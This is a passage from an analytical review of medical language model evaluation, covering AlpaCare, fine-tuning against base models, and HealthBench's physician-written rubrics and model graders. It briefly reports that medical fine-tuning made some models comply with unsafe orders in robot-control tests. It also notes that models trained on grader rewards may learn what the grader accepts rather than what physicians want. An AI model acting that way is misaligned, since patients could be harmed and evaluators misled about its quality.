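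The free-text results look completely different, but the published averages for MedInstruct-test need correcting. Only AlpaCare's matches the average of its four win rates. MedAlpaca's win rates were 45.1, 33.5, 34.0 and 29.2, which average 35.5, but the published figure is 28.1. ChatDoctor's published average is also too low, and those of the other three rivals are too high. With the averages corrected, AlpaCare still comes first, but its lead over the best rival falls from 25 points to 18, and its relative gain falls from the 90% that Zhang and colleagues claim to 51%. On iCliniq the published averages are right, but AlpaCare's 53.6 is only 82% higher than the best rival's 29.5, not 130% as claimed.

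Some of the individual win rates may be wrong too. An appendix gives Alpaca's win rate against text-davinci-003 on MedInstruct-test as 35.0, but the main table gives 25.0. The higher figure would make Alpaca's average 23.2.

### GPT-3.5-turbo as teacher and judge

GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the responses used to train AlpaCare and then judged AlpaCare's answers. This is worse than the usual problem of a judge from the same family as one of the models, because AlpaCare was trained to copy the judge itself. AlpaCare won about half of its comparisons with GPT-3.5-turbo, as a good imitation would. It also won 47% to 48% of comparisons with GPT-4, which is hard to believe as a measure of medical knowledge because AlpaCare answered barely a third of MedQA questions correctly.

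Zhang and colleagues anticipated this objection and repeated the test with Claude 2, made by a different company, as the judge. On iCliniq, AlpaCare's win rate fell to 38.8%, and its lead over the best rival fell from 24 points to 12. The drop was largest when Claude 2 compared AlpaCare's answers with its own. It preferred AlpaCare's only 17% of the time, whereas GPT-3.5-turbo had preferred them 50% of the time. Either judge could be the biased one. On MedInstruct-test, AlpaCare's published average under Claude 2 is 31.5%, but its four win rates average 48.4%, so this time the arithmetic error understates AlpaCare's result. Its best rival, Baize-Healthcare, averaged 25.6%. AlpaCare therefore leads the other small models under both judges, but the size of its lead depends on which judge is used.

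Zhang and colleagues also tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA and the much stronger Llama 3 on the same data. AlpaCare's average win rate on the two free-text tests rose from about 53.5% to 54.5% with the larger LLaMA and to about 57% with Llama 3. If the judges had been rewarding medical quality, the win rate should have risen a good deal more with a base model that had so much more knowledge. They may instead have been rewarding how well a model had picked up a way of answering, which could easily stay the same with a stronger base model.

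Alpaca is a good control for AlpaCare in most respects, because each model learned from 52,000 examples with the same training set-up. But text-davinci-003 wrote Alpaca's training responses, and it is an older model than the one that wrote AlpaCare's. AlpaCare's advantage could come from its medical subject matter, the variety of its instructions or a better model writing its responses, and Zhang and colleagues ran no experiment that separates these explanations.

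### Why tuning changes obedience more than knowledge

All 52,000 responses address the request, keep more or less to the expected form and stop when finished, so each pass through the data trains the model on this way of answering 52,000 times. A particular fact, such as the effect of an antibiotic on warfarin, may appear a few times or never, whereas pre-training data can contain it in hundreds of different wordings. Tuning therefore teaches a manner of answering very efficiently, but it is an inefficient way to teach medicine. In an extreme case, forty examples were enough to transform Med-PaLM's ratings.

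An example from MedInstruct-test fits this account. Someone reports constant tiredness and hair loss, and asks what might be causing them and whether to seek immediate attention. The untuned LLaMA replied in one sentence that anaemia, thyroid disorders and autoimmune diseases can cause both. AlpaCare listed an underactive thyroid, iron deficiency, stress and poor nutrition, then described the symptoms that would make the matter urgent. Zhang and colleagues present this as a gain in correctness, but the untuned model had already named the two main likely causes, and its answer lacked advice on whether to seek immediate attention.

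In another example, the models were asked for a brief account of metoprolol, a beta blocker, in bullet points. Zhang and colleagues present the example as a success for helpfulness, and AlpaCare was the only model to use bullet points as asked. But its list of people who should not take the drug left out those with asthma, for whom beta blockers are a well-known danger. Both PMC-LLaMA and the untuned LLaMA mentioned asthma.

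Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, looked for the same pattern inside models. They compared medical versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Phi-3.5 with their base models and found that fine-tuning had altered the weights only slightly and left most of the same neurons active on medical text. When they removed the changes made by fine-tuning, the medical Llama's average accuracy on ten medical tests fell from 72% to 25%. On CareQA, a set of multiple-choice questions, it fell from 67.8% to 9.4%, far below chance. A model that only lacked medical knowledge would score close to chance, so this one had presumably stopped answering in the required form. For the medical version of Phi, whose base model could already follow instructions, the average fell only from 79.3% to 78.9%.

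### What three medical students preferred

Zhang and colleagues also ran a human study with the larger, 13-billion-parameter AlpaCare. They drew 50 prompts at random from each free-text test and showed three medical students the answers from AlpaCare and PMC-LLaMA. The students judged correctness and helpfulness separately, because an answer can be right but too wordy or vague to be of use. If at least two students preferred the same answer, it won. Otherwise the result was a tie, which could mean either that the answers seemed equal or that the students all disagreed.

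| Out of 100 prompts | AlpaCare preferred | PMC-LLaMA preferred | Tie | AlpaCare's lead | Lead claimed in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 54 | 12 | 34 | 42 | 12 |
| Helpfulness | 69 | 20 | 11 | 49 | 49 |

The claimed lead for helpfulness matches the counts in the figure, but the claimed lead for correctness, "+12", should be 42. The 12 is probably a mistake, perhaps PMC-LLaMA's own count, and it understates AlpaCare's lead.

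The slip matters because Zhang and colleagues say that AlpaCare improved more in helpfulness than in correctness, as one would expect if tuning teaches a model to follow instructions but doesn't teach it facts. Leads of 49 on helpfulness and 12 on correctness would strongly support that claim, but leads of 49 and 42 hardly do. If ties are left out, the order reverses, with AlpaCare winning 82% of the decided comparisons on correctness (54 of 66) and 78% on helpfulness (69 of 89). The theory may well be right, but the evidence for it comes from the exam scores, not the students' judgements.

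The students preferred AlpaCare by 54 to 12, a split too large to be due to chance. But the result shows little about the value of medical instructions, because the students never saw an answer from Alpaca or the untuned LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues chose PMC-LLaMA as the best rival of that size, yet Alpaca had beaten it on iCliniq by 31.3% to 25.4%. They don't report how often the students agreed or whether the students knew which model wrote each answer.

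### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a model's loss of existing abilities when further training overwrites the parameters that supported them. A language model uses the same parameters for every task. Each step of medical training adjusts them to make the medical responses more probable, and a purely medical dataset contains nothing to correct the change if the same step makes the model worse at arithmetic or at keeping to a word limit.

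Researchers look for forgetting with tests from outside the new subject. Zhang and colleagues used four:

- AlpacaFarm has general free-text instructions, and a model grader again compared the answers with those of the four commercial models.
- MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of school and university subjects.
- BBH (BIG-Bench Hard) consists mostly of reasoning puzzles, such as working out whether a series of directions leads back to the starting point.
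- TruthfulQA asks questions that invite a popular but false answer.

| Test | Alpaca | MedAlpaca | AlpaCare |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (win rate) | 22.7 | 25.8 | 40.7 |
| MMLU | 40.8 | 41.7 | 45.6 |
| BBH | 32.4 | 30.6 | 34.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 25.6 | 24.6 | 27.5 |
| Average | 30.4 | 30.7 | 37.0 |

AlpaCare's average is 6.3 points higher than that of MedAlpaca, the best of the models it was compared with. AlpacaFarm accounts for 3.7 of those points, and it has the same weaknesses as the medical free-text tests, since it too favours the style that AlpaCare had copied from GPT-3.5-turbo. The gains on the other tests are smaller but more convincing. Some of the gain on MMLU could come from its medical subjects, such as anatomy and clinical knowledge, but that can't explain the gain on BBH.

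Measuring forgetting directly requires testing the same model before and after training, but Zhang and colleagues give no scores on these tests for the untuned LLaMA. Their results show that AlpaCare did better outside medicine than other tuned models, though it could have lost some ability that the others had lost too.

IFEval is a sharper test for a hospital's purposes. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. In *MEDIC*, Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues (2024) add IFEval and two sets of mathematics problems to their clinical tests to check whether models have forgotten general skills. They found that neither greater size nor medical fine-tuning made a model better in all areas.

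### Medical models against their own base models

The AlpaCare study did not compare the model before and after its medical training. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) makes that comparison for seven other medical LLMs. It tests each one and the exact model it was built from on 13 sets of multiple-choice medical questions, including MedQA.

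The team chose a separate prompt for each model. They combined eleven layouts, ten random and one standard, with ten sets of three worked examples, then tried all 110 combinations on separate practice questions and kept the one that worked best for that model. The differences between layouts look trivial. On one test, Clinical Camel did best with the word "Question" between asterisks, while its base model, Llama 2, did best with three hash signs before the word.

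They used a bootstrap to decide whether a difference in accuracy was real. They drew questions at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they had a new set of the same size, and calculated the difference in accuracy between the two models on it. They did this 10,000 times. The medical model won if the middle 95% of the differences all favoured it, lost if they all favoured the base model, and tied otherwise.

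With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. These figures are averages of the seven models' percentages. The underlying counts, worked out from each model's percentages, are more informative:

| Medical model | Base model | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama 3 70B Instruct | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 9 | 4 |
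| Clinical Camel-70B | Llama 2 70B | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama 3 8B | 1 | 8 | 4 |
| Meditron-7B | Llama 2 7B | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| BioMistral-7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| BioMedGPT-LM-7B | Llama 2 7B Chat | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| All | | 11 | 44 | 34 |

(Clinical Camel has only 11 results because its developers had trained it on part of MedQA.)

The medical models won only 11 of 89 comparisons, a poor result for medical training, and about two of those wins could be luck because the team did not correct for the number of comparisons. Two small models account for 22 of the 34 losses. In a second version of the test, where the models could output only the letter of an option, losses fell to 13 while wins barely changed, at ten. Most of the original losses therefore came from models that gave no clear answer when they could write freely, which reflects a failure to follow instructions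 rather than a loss of medical knowledge.

Jeong and colleagues also show how earlier papers could have reached the opposite conclusion. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of comparisons under the strict rules. With the same models and questions, the figure rose to 70.5% when the team chose the prompt to suit only the medical model and counted any difference in accuracy as a win.

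Medical training might improve more than exam performance, and Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) extended their work to clinical notes and three more models in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. With worked examples, the medical models won 26.7% of comparisons with general models on notes, tied 16.7% and lost 56.7%. This result covers only 30 comparisons, because most notes were too long to fit beside the examples. The three remaining datasets mostly test whether a model can expand an abbreviation or tell if one sentence follows from another. Without examples, the medical models won 28% of comparisons across all eight datasets and lost 36%.

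On the notes, with no examples in the prompt, Clinical Camel beat its base model on seven of the eight datasets and the first version of Med42-70B did so on six, with no losses. Both were built on a Llama 2 without instruction tuning, so part of their advantage was that they answered the question. When examples showed the base model what to do, Clinical Camel won on none of the three datasets and lost on two.

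The strongest result in favour of medical training came when the team fine-tuned both models in each pair on the training questions for each test. The medical models then won 54% of the exam comparisons and lost none, though their average lead was only 1.6 percentage points. On clinical notes, 91% of the comparisons were ties. Medical pre-training apparently helped with exam questions but made little difference on clinical notes.

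Jeong and colleagues think the base models had probably already been trained on most of the material used to train the medical models. Nearly all the medical models were trained on text from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and the open datasets that developers commonly use to train general models also include PubMed text. All their tests were multiple-choice, and they accept that medical models might do better on open-ended questions.

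### Stronger gains where the base model is weak

If general models have already been trained on PubMed, further medical training should help most in areas where their training data was sparse. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued training three models on 7.3 million German medical documents from the web. On four German medical tests, the two models with about 7 billion parameters gained 6 to 7 points on average. The model with 24 billion parameters, which started from a much higher score, gained 1.6.

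The further training also weakened the models' ability to follow instructions. Blending each trained model with its original restored some of that ability and, on average, slightly improved test scores. But the blended models were wordier and sometimes mixed languages, and a German patient would notice these faults before any gain in accuracy.

In *Fully Open Meditron*, Theimer-Lienhard, El-Amin and colleagues (2026) tuned six general models on about 600,000 medical examples, nearly two-thirds of them machine-written. All six raised their average score across four exam-style tests and the free-text HealthBench. Apertus-70B's average rose from 47.2 to 53.8. The smaller Apertus-8B gained 12.8 points, but 7.6 of those came from PubMedQA, where its accuracy rose from 37.6% to 75.6%. Picking yes, no or maybe at random would give 33%, so the base model had probably struggled with the answer format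 more than with the research. Gemma 3, the strongest of the six before tuning, gained about one point.

In tests by Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, a model grader preferred the answers of all the tuned models to those of their base models, with adjusted win rates of 67% to 92% for those built on fully open bases. The researchers admit that the grader agrees with human raters less than a typical human does and is worse than clinicians at detecting harm. The grader made mistakes in one of the published verdicts. A doctor who names a Swiss hospital asks about blood markers after a head injury in a 14-year-old. The tuned Gemma's answer includes a claim about which markers the hospital's laboratory routinely measures, though the question doesn't include this information, and the grader praises the answer for tailoring the advice. The grader also faults the rival answer for omitting a marker that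 the answer did describe.

### Higher exam scores, weaker answers

The same paper has before-and-after scores for medical models from other developers, and they put exam results and free-text results side by side.

| Base model and medical version | MedQA before | MedQA after | HealthBench before | HealthBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma | 76.2 | 86.1 | 57.5 | 55.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, Meditron | 84.3 | 84.6 | 20.3 | 13.1 |
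| Phi-3.5-mini, MediPhi | 57.2 | 57.5 | 28.8 | 25.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, Fully Open Meditron | 76.2 | 77.6 | 57.5 | 58.0 |
| Apertus-70B, Fully Open Meditron | 60.6 | 68.6 | 43.7 | 51.9 |

A different model graded HealthBench for the Llama and Phi rows, so the scores are comparable only within a row. In the first three rows, medical training raised the exam score and lowered the free-text score. The Fully Open Meditron versions improved on both. The difference could come from their training data, which included open-ended patient cases as well as exam questions, but their developers also chose the tests and the grader.

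Ren and colleagues found that gains on exams did not carry over to real hospital data. Two small medical models, MedGemma-4B and m1-7B-23K, had improved on exams such as MedQA but did worse than their base models on decisions drawn from patient records. Qwen3-8B, a general model, had the best average among the open models with under 10 billion parameters, at 43.6%. Ren and colleagues attribute the medical models' weaker results to tuning data that comes largely from exams or from other models.

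m1-7B-23K also appears in *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), where it and two other small medical models each scored zero overall on the hardest HealthBench questions. Their marks for following instructions were about 32 out of 100. Their base models did not take the test, so the zeros can't be put down to medical training.

Direct tests of instruction-following suggest that medical adaptation does weaken it. Yuan and colleagues found that Lingshu, a medical adaptation of Qwen2.5-VL, scored 80.4 and 82.6 in its two sizes on their test of required formats, well below the general model. They also found that poor instruction-following can distort other measurements, producing scores as low as 2.25 on a general knowledge test that barely reflect what a model knows. Their own medical model stayed close to its base, so the loss is avoidable, although they were promoting that model.

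The usual remedy is to mix general examples into the medical training data to help preserve the model's general abilities. Alqahtani reports that the medical model Aloe was trained on one part general data to eight parts medical. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used about a tenth general data and describe the overall loss of general ability as mild, although some of their models still became worse at following instructions. They suggest adjusting the share of general data for each base model.

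General tuning also teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, and medical training can weaken this. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning made the UltraMedical models consistently safer than their base models, but made Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe less safe. The researchers attribute the loss of safety to training on clinical questions, which rewards a model for complying every time. A robot attendant controlled by such a model may carry out an order that it should have refused.

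## HealthBench and grading against physicians' criteria

Several of the medical models in the last section gained points on MedQA but lost points on HealthBench, a free-text test that OpenAI released in May 2025. When clinicians rate a model's answers directly, as they did for Med-PaLM, their ratings apply only to those answers, so anyone with a new model has to recruit clinicians again. For HealthBench, OpenAI had physicians write a rubric for each conversation in advance, and a model grader can check any number of new replies against it.

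### Conversations, themes and axes

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, and the model being tested writes the next reply in each. Language models generated most of the conversations, some from search queries and others from attempts to provoke bad answers, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a Chinese benchmark and compares it with HealthBench. HealthBench's 262 physicians, who had practised in 60 countries, wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation.

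Each conversation belongs to one of seven themes. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the guide to a free public version of the test, lists each theme and its size.

| Theme | What the model has to do | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | Adapt to local resources and ways of providing care | 1,097 |
| Responding under uncertainty | Handle ambiguous symptoms and unsettled evidence | 1,071 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | Match the user's level of knowledge | 919 |
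| Context seeking | Notice that information is missing and ask for it | 594 |
| Emergency referrals | Recognise an emergency and direct the user to care | 482 |
| Health data tasks | Write clinical documents and work with health data | 477 |
| Response depth | Give as much detail as the user needs | 360 |

*Health-SCORE* (2026) notes that leading models did worst on health data tasks. This theme is the closest to the work that clinicians requested in MedAlign, but it makes up less than a tenth of the benchmark.

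Each criterion also belongs to an axis, which is the quality it tests. Completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria, accuracy for 33%, awareness of context for 16%, quality of communication for 8% and instruction-following for 4%. There are only about 1,900 instruction-following criteria for 5,000 conversations, so more than half of the conversations have none. Other axes cover whether an answer is correct and fits the patient. A model could ignore every word limit in HealthBench and lose few points, so a high total is poor evidence that it follows a doctor's instructions about the form of an answer.

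### How an answer gets its score

As in the warfarin rubric, each criterion carries positive or negative points. The score for one conversation is

score = (sum of the points for all criteria the answer meets) / (sum of all the positive points).

Inspect Evals illustrates this with a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants her to start insulin, but she is afraid of needles and of low blood sugar. The last column below is for an invented answer that ignores her fear of needles and makes up a test result.

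| Criterion | Points | Does the invented answer meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Explains why she needs insulin | 5 | Yes |
| Explains how to monitor her safety | 7 | Yes |
| Addresses her fear of needles | 6 | No |
| Tells her to consult her doctor about doses | 4 | Yes |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Yes |
| Gives an overly technical explanation | −2 | No |

The answer scores 5 + 7 + 4 − 8 = 8 points out of a possible 22, or 36%. If it also reassured her about needles, it would score 14 out of 22, or 64%, despite the made-up test result, so good advice can outweigh a serious fault. An answer that met only the criterion about doses and made something up would score −4 out of 22, or −18%.

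The benchmark score is the average over all conversations, with a negative average counted as zero. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in the original version, receives the conversation, the answer and one criterion at a time, and decides only whether the answer meets that criterion.

### The Consensus and Hard subsets

HealthBench Consensus uses only 34 criteria, all for important behaviours on which physicians strongly agreed, and covers 3,671 conversations. HealthBench Hard consists of 1,000 conversations on which leading models had scored badly. OpenAI published these scores when it released GPT-5 in 2025:

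| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

GPT-4o scored 88.7% on one HealthBench subset and zero on another, Hard, so a HealthBench score means little without the name of the subset. HealthBench also reports any negative average as zero. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) reports zero on Hard for almost every training method tested on models with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The three small medical models in the last section that scored zero on Hard may also have had negative averages, in which case their performance could differ greatly despite their equal scores.

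Scores from 2026 are hard to compare with these. LLM Reference's *HealthBench* lists GPT-5.6 at 55.6% in June 2026, almost 12 points below GPT-5 a year earlier. On HealthBench Hard, LLM Reference lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 31.1%, 15 points below GPT-5. Neither listing names the grader, so the lower scores may come from a change in scoring rather than a worse model.

OpenAI now also adjusts scores for length, since a long answer has more chances to meet a criterion. The adjustment raised those two scores to 57.0% and 33.1%, for answers that averaged about 1,750 characters. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* reports almost no correlation between length and score (0.08 at most). But the methods it compared produced answers of similar average length, from 1,157 to 1,700 characters, so the result doesn't rule out an advantage for a model that writes three times as much.

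Physicians also wrote replies to the conversations. Without AI, they scored 13%, according to Inspect Evals. When they worked from replies by September 2024 models, they scored 31%, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that their edits improved the models' replies. When they worked from replies by April 2025 models, they scored 48%, compared with 49% for the models alone.

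HealthBench rewards fairly full replies, and doctors don't usually write at length to patients, so their 13% score doesn't mean that they get most health questions wrong. Completeness is the largest axis, and a doctor who types a few correct sentences, as many did for the Med-PaLM 2 study, will miss most of the points on a list of 11 criteria.

### HealthBench Professional

In April 2026 OpenAI released a second benchmark with 525 tasks for clinicians, covering consultations about a patient's care, writing and documentation, and medical research. According to the abstract in Wizwand's *HealthBench Professional*, a physician wrote a conversation for each task with ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff, and at least three physicians wrote and revised the criteria. As in the original HealthBench, the model writes the next reply. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes the published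 figure as a length-adjusted score from 0 to 100.

OpenAI chose the 525 tasks from 15,079 candidates. It favoured tasks that were difficult for its own recent models, making them about 3.5 times as common as they were among the candidates. About a third of the 525 come from physicians who were trying to make a model fail. The scores therefore understate how well the models would do on ordinary questions.

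| Model or baseline | Score | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | July 2026 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians (using GPT-5.4) | 59.0 | at launch |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | at launch |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 | at launch |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 | at launch |
| Physicians | 43.7 | at launch |

The top score comes from LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*, which warns that it isn't comparable with those in Anthropic's own reports. Of the others, the Claude and Gemini scores come from Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* and the rest from Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians* reports that the physicians answered tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access. Their score is a much stronger baseline than the 13% on the original benchmark, and GPT-5.4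 on its own beat the physicians by only 4.4 points.

Most of the differences in the lower half of the table are too small to rank the models. In Inspect Evals' runs on 250 HealthBench conversations, the standard error was about 1.9 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 30 points between single conversations. If scores on the 525 professional tasks vary as much, each model's score has a 95% margin of about 2.6 points either way. GPT-5.4's 1.1-point lead over Claude Opus 4.7 is well within that margin. Running inside ChatGPT for Clinicians raised GPT-5.4's score by 11 points, which is more than the margin, so the product around a model can matter more than the choice of model.

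### How well the grader agrees with physicians

OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 as a grader by comparing its verdicts with physicians' in 60,896 cases, each about whether one answer met one criterion. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 did better than the average physician in five of the seven themes, with a macro-F1 of 0.709.

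Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for "met" verdicts and one for "not met". Each score is twice the number of criteria on which both sides gave that verdict, divided by the total number of times the two sides gave it. If a physician and a grader each mark 60 of 100 criteria as met, and 46 of these are the same, they also agree on 26 of the 40 that each marks as not met. The two scores are then 92/120 and 52/80, which average 0.71. A grader with this score, which is about the same as GPT-4.1's, would thus disagree with the physician on 28 of the 100 criteria. Random verdicts would score about 0.5.

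The average physician is a modest standard of comparison, for the same reason as in MedAlign. Ismail and colleagues found that three newer graders agreed with clinicians on 93% to 95% of 552 verdicts. This is raw agreement, so it can't be compared with a macro-F1 score. They also returned a verdict to the clinician whenever at least two graders disagreed with it, which may have increased the agreement.

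### From single criteria to whole answers

Good agreement on single criteria doesn't guarantee a correct score for the whole answer. If a grader has a 28% chance of being wrong on each criterion, and its errors are independent, it will get all 11 verdicts for an answer right only about 3% of the time. This makes the score of a single answer very unreliable, but the average over 5,000 conversations can still be accurate because mistakes in both directions partly cancel out.

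Grading errors don't cancel out if the grader is consistently strict or lenient. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and two groups of physicians judge the same 82,500 pairs of answer and criterion. GPT-5.1's macro-F1 against the two groups averaged 0.759, close to the average of 0.772 between the groups. But GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9% of criteria as met, while the physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. A grader can therefore do well on macro-F1, the usual check, and still shift every model's score by 14 points or more.

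After training on physicians' verdicts, a small model, Qwen3-8B, agreed more closely with the physicians, with an average macro-F1 of 0.826. Graders can evidently learn how strict to be, but this requires paying physicians to produce tens of thousands of verdicts.

The evidence on grading whole answers is less encouraging. In *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 graded answers to English questions about skin conditions, wounds and general health. Their overall grades had average correlations of only 0.34 to 0.43 with experts' ratings. These models are older and had no list of criteria for each question, so the result doesn't measure HealthBench's grading. To test that, researchers would need physicians to rank complete answers without seeing the criteria, then compare the rankings with HealthBench scores. They can't use the 60,896 verdicts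 for this because each concerns a single criterion.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

In September 2026, Farrow, Li and colleagues put errors into answers to test how often grading criteria miss errors that the criteria's writers did not foresee (*When Rubrics Fail*). OpenAI's o3 wrote replies to 500 HealthBench questions and to questions from two other benchmarks, one of them HealthBench Professional. Two models decided which of 13 kinds of error, such as a wrong dose, a missed drug interaction or an invented study, could fit each reply. Another model then inserted one error and left the rest of the text unchanged.

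Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench replies, with two reviewers for each reply. In 80% of their reviews, they thought the error could change the diagnosis or treatment. The benchmark's usual grader then scored each reply with and without the error, using the same criteria.

If the criteria caught the errors, the original would always score higher, but on all three benchmarks the most common result was a tie. Farrow and colleagues' summary score is the share of pairs in which the original scored higher plus half the share of ties, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. HealthBench got 0.599, which means the original outscored the version with the error only 20 percentage points more often than the reverse. HealthBench Professional was close to chance, probably because it has about two criteria per task, while HealthBench has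 about 11.

The original scored higher in most pairs for only three of the 13 kinds of error. The reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds, such as a blood pressure target, could affect treatment, yet these were among the errors the criteria caught least often. An answer can still meet a criterion like "recommends a suitable painkiller" when the dose is ten times too high. In a separate test with known false answers, criteria that checked specific facts contributed most to detecting them. When the researchers removed these criteria, ties on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%.

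Some of the ties may be fair, because about a fifth of the reviews found no effect on diagnosis or treatment. The errors are also artificial, and nobody had checked that o3's original replies were free of errors. In real use, a model that gets doses wrong may also make mistakes that the criteria do cover, so HealthBench could still rank it below a better model. Even then, a high score would not show that an answer is safe to follow. Ties were also the most common result when Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2 graded 2,039 of the HealthBench pairs, so one weak grader does not explain them.

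Farrow and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they added a criterion for each kind of error, and the grader then caught 91% of the invented evidence and 62% of the wrong treatments. But these criteria specify what to look for, and the grader often flagged real studies as invented, especially those published after its training ended. Second, they had a model search the web for evidence on each claim in 380 pairs that had tied. This caught about 78% of the inserted errors but also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original replies. Some of those flags may have been correct, and a clinician would have to check them all.

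Longer lists of criteria would help, but they would take more of physicians' time. In Zheng and colleagues' study, physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case with its 30 criteria, and another two to four hours reviewing it.

### Another grader, another score

Ren and colleagues scored the same Qwen2.5-7B answers to 500 HealthBench questions, changing only the grader. The score was 24.7% with GPT-4.1 and 42.0% with the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. This 17-point difference is larger than the one between o1 and GPT-4o in OpenAI's table of HealthBench scores.

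Graders disagree partly because of how the criteria are worded. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the examples "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", which leave the grader to decide what counts as overstated or appropriate. A strict grader and a lenient one can both apply such a criterion reasonably and reach opposite verdicts.

The Inspect Evals team repeated some of OpenAI's tests with GPT-4o mini as the grader. They had found no significant difference in how well three inexpensive graders agreed with physicians, but their scores on HealthBench Hard differed considerably from OpenAI's.

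| Model | Hard, as OpenAI reported it | Hard, with GPT-4o mini as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 24.3% |
| o1 | 8% | 18.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2% | 20.5% |

The range shrank from 17 points to six, and Claude moved ahead of o1. The repeat used only 250 of the 1,000 conversations and a later version of Gemini, so the grader may not explain all of the change. Still, sampling error alone is very unlikely to explain Claude's rise from 2% to 20.5%.

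Rankings seem to change less than scores when the grader changes. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-5.1 with their own grader, four of the top five models stayed in the top five, though only two of the top three stayed in the top three. Comparing models is reasonable if the same grader scored them all, but many published HealthBench figures come from different graders. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), for example, used GPT-5 mini because GPT-4.1 was slow and expensive, so its scores can't be compared directly with OpenAI's.

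The choice of grader matters even more when developers train models on the criteria. *Health-SCORE* condenses HealthBench's criteria into general ones that can serve as training rewards. In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, GPT-4.1 both supplied a training reward and graded the final test. A model trained this way may learn what GPT-4.1 accepts as well as what physicians want, and the test score doesn't distinguish between them.

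### A developer's own benchmark

OpenAI chose HealthBench's themes, recruited the physicians, supplied the grader and sells the top-scoring models. At launch, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 52% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 35%.

OpenAI's evaluations could favour its own models without anyone cheating. In *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI explains that feedback from its network of more than 260 physicians informs how ChatGPT responds and becomes criteria for its evaluations. If these physicians like replies that ask a follow-up question and end with warning signs, OpenAI's models will learn to write such replies, which will also score well on its tests. A rival model that gives equally safe advice in another form would lose points.

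In OpenAI's defence, it published the conversations and criteria, so others can inspect them and run the test. Inspect Evals did so in December 2025, and o3 (50.5%) was still ahead of the newer Gemini 3 Pro (44.3%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (41.5%), though the grader was again an OpenAI model. For HealthBench Professional, OpenAI favoured tasks that were difficult for its own models, which should have put them at a disadvantage, but the tasks came from conversations with its own product.

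Results from elsewhere are mixed. On ClinConsensus, which Alibaba developed with Chinese physicians, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 came first and Alibaba's own Qwen models were not in the top three. This is some evidence that OpenAI's lead is real, but the grader was GPT-5.1, another OpenAI model. In Ismail and colleagues' study, where clinicians did the grading, Claude came first.

OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians review 3,500 replies. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's replies above those from other physicians and older models. This comparison used physicians instead of a model as graders, but OpenAI doesn't report results for other companies' models. The objection will remain until physicians with no ties to a developer grade answers from several companies' models without knowing which model wrote each one.

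### When an average hides an essential failure

In the insulin example, an answer with a made-up test result could still score 64%. Zheng and colleagues designed ClinConsensus to deal with a related problem, answers that collect points for minor things and leave out what matters. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria of equal weight, and an answer gets no credit until it meets ten. An answer that meets s criteria scores

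max(0, s − 9) / 21.

They chose ten because physicians' answers to 285 of the cases met 10.2 criteria on average, as judged by other physicians. The main results use GPT-5.1 as the grader, which is stricter than physicians, so the models' answers were graded more strictly than the physicians' answers used to set the threshold.

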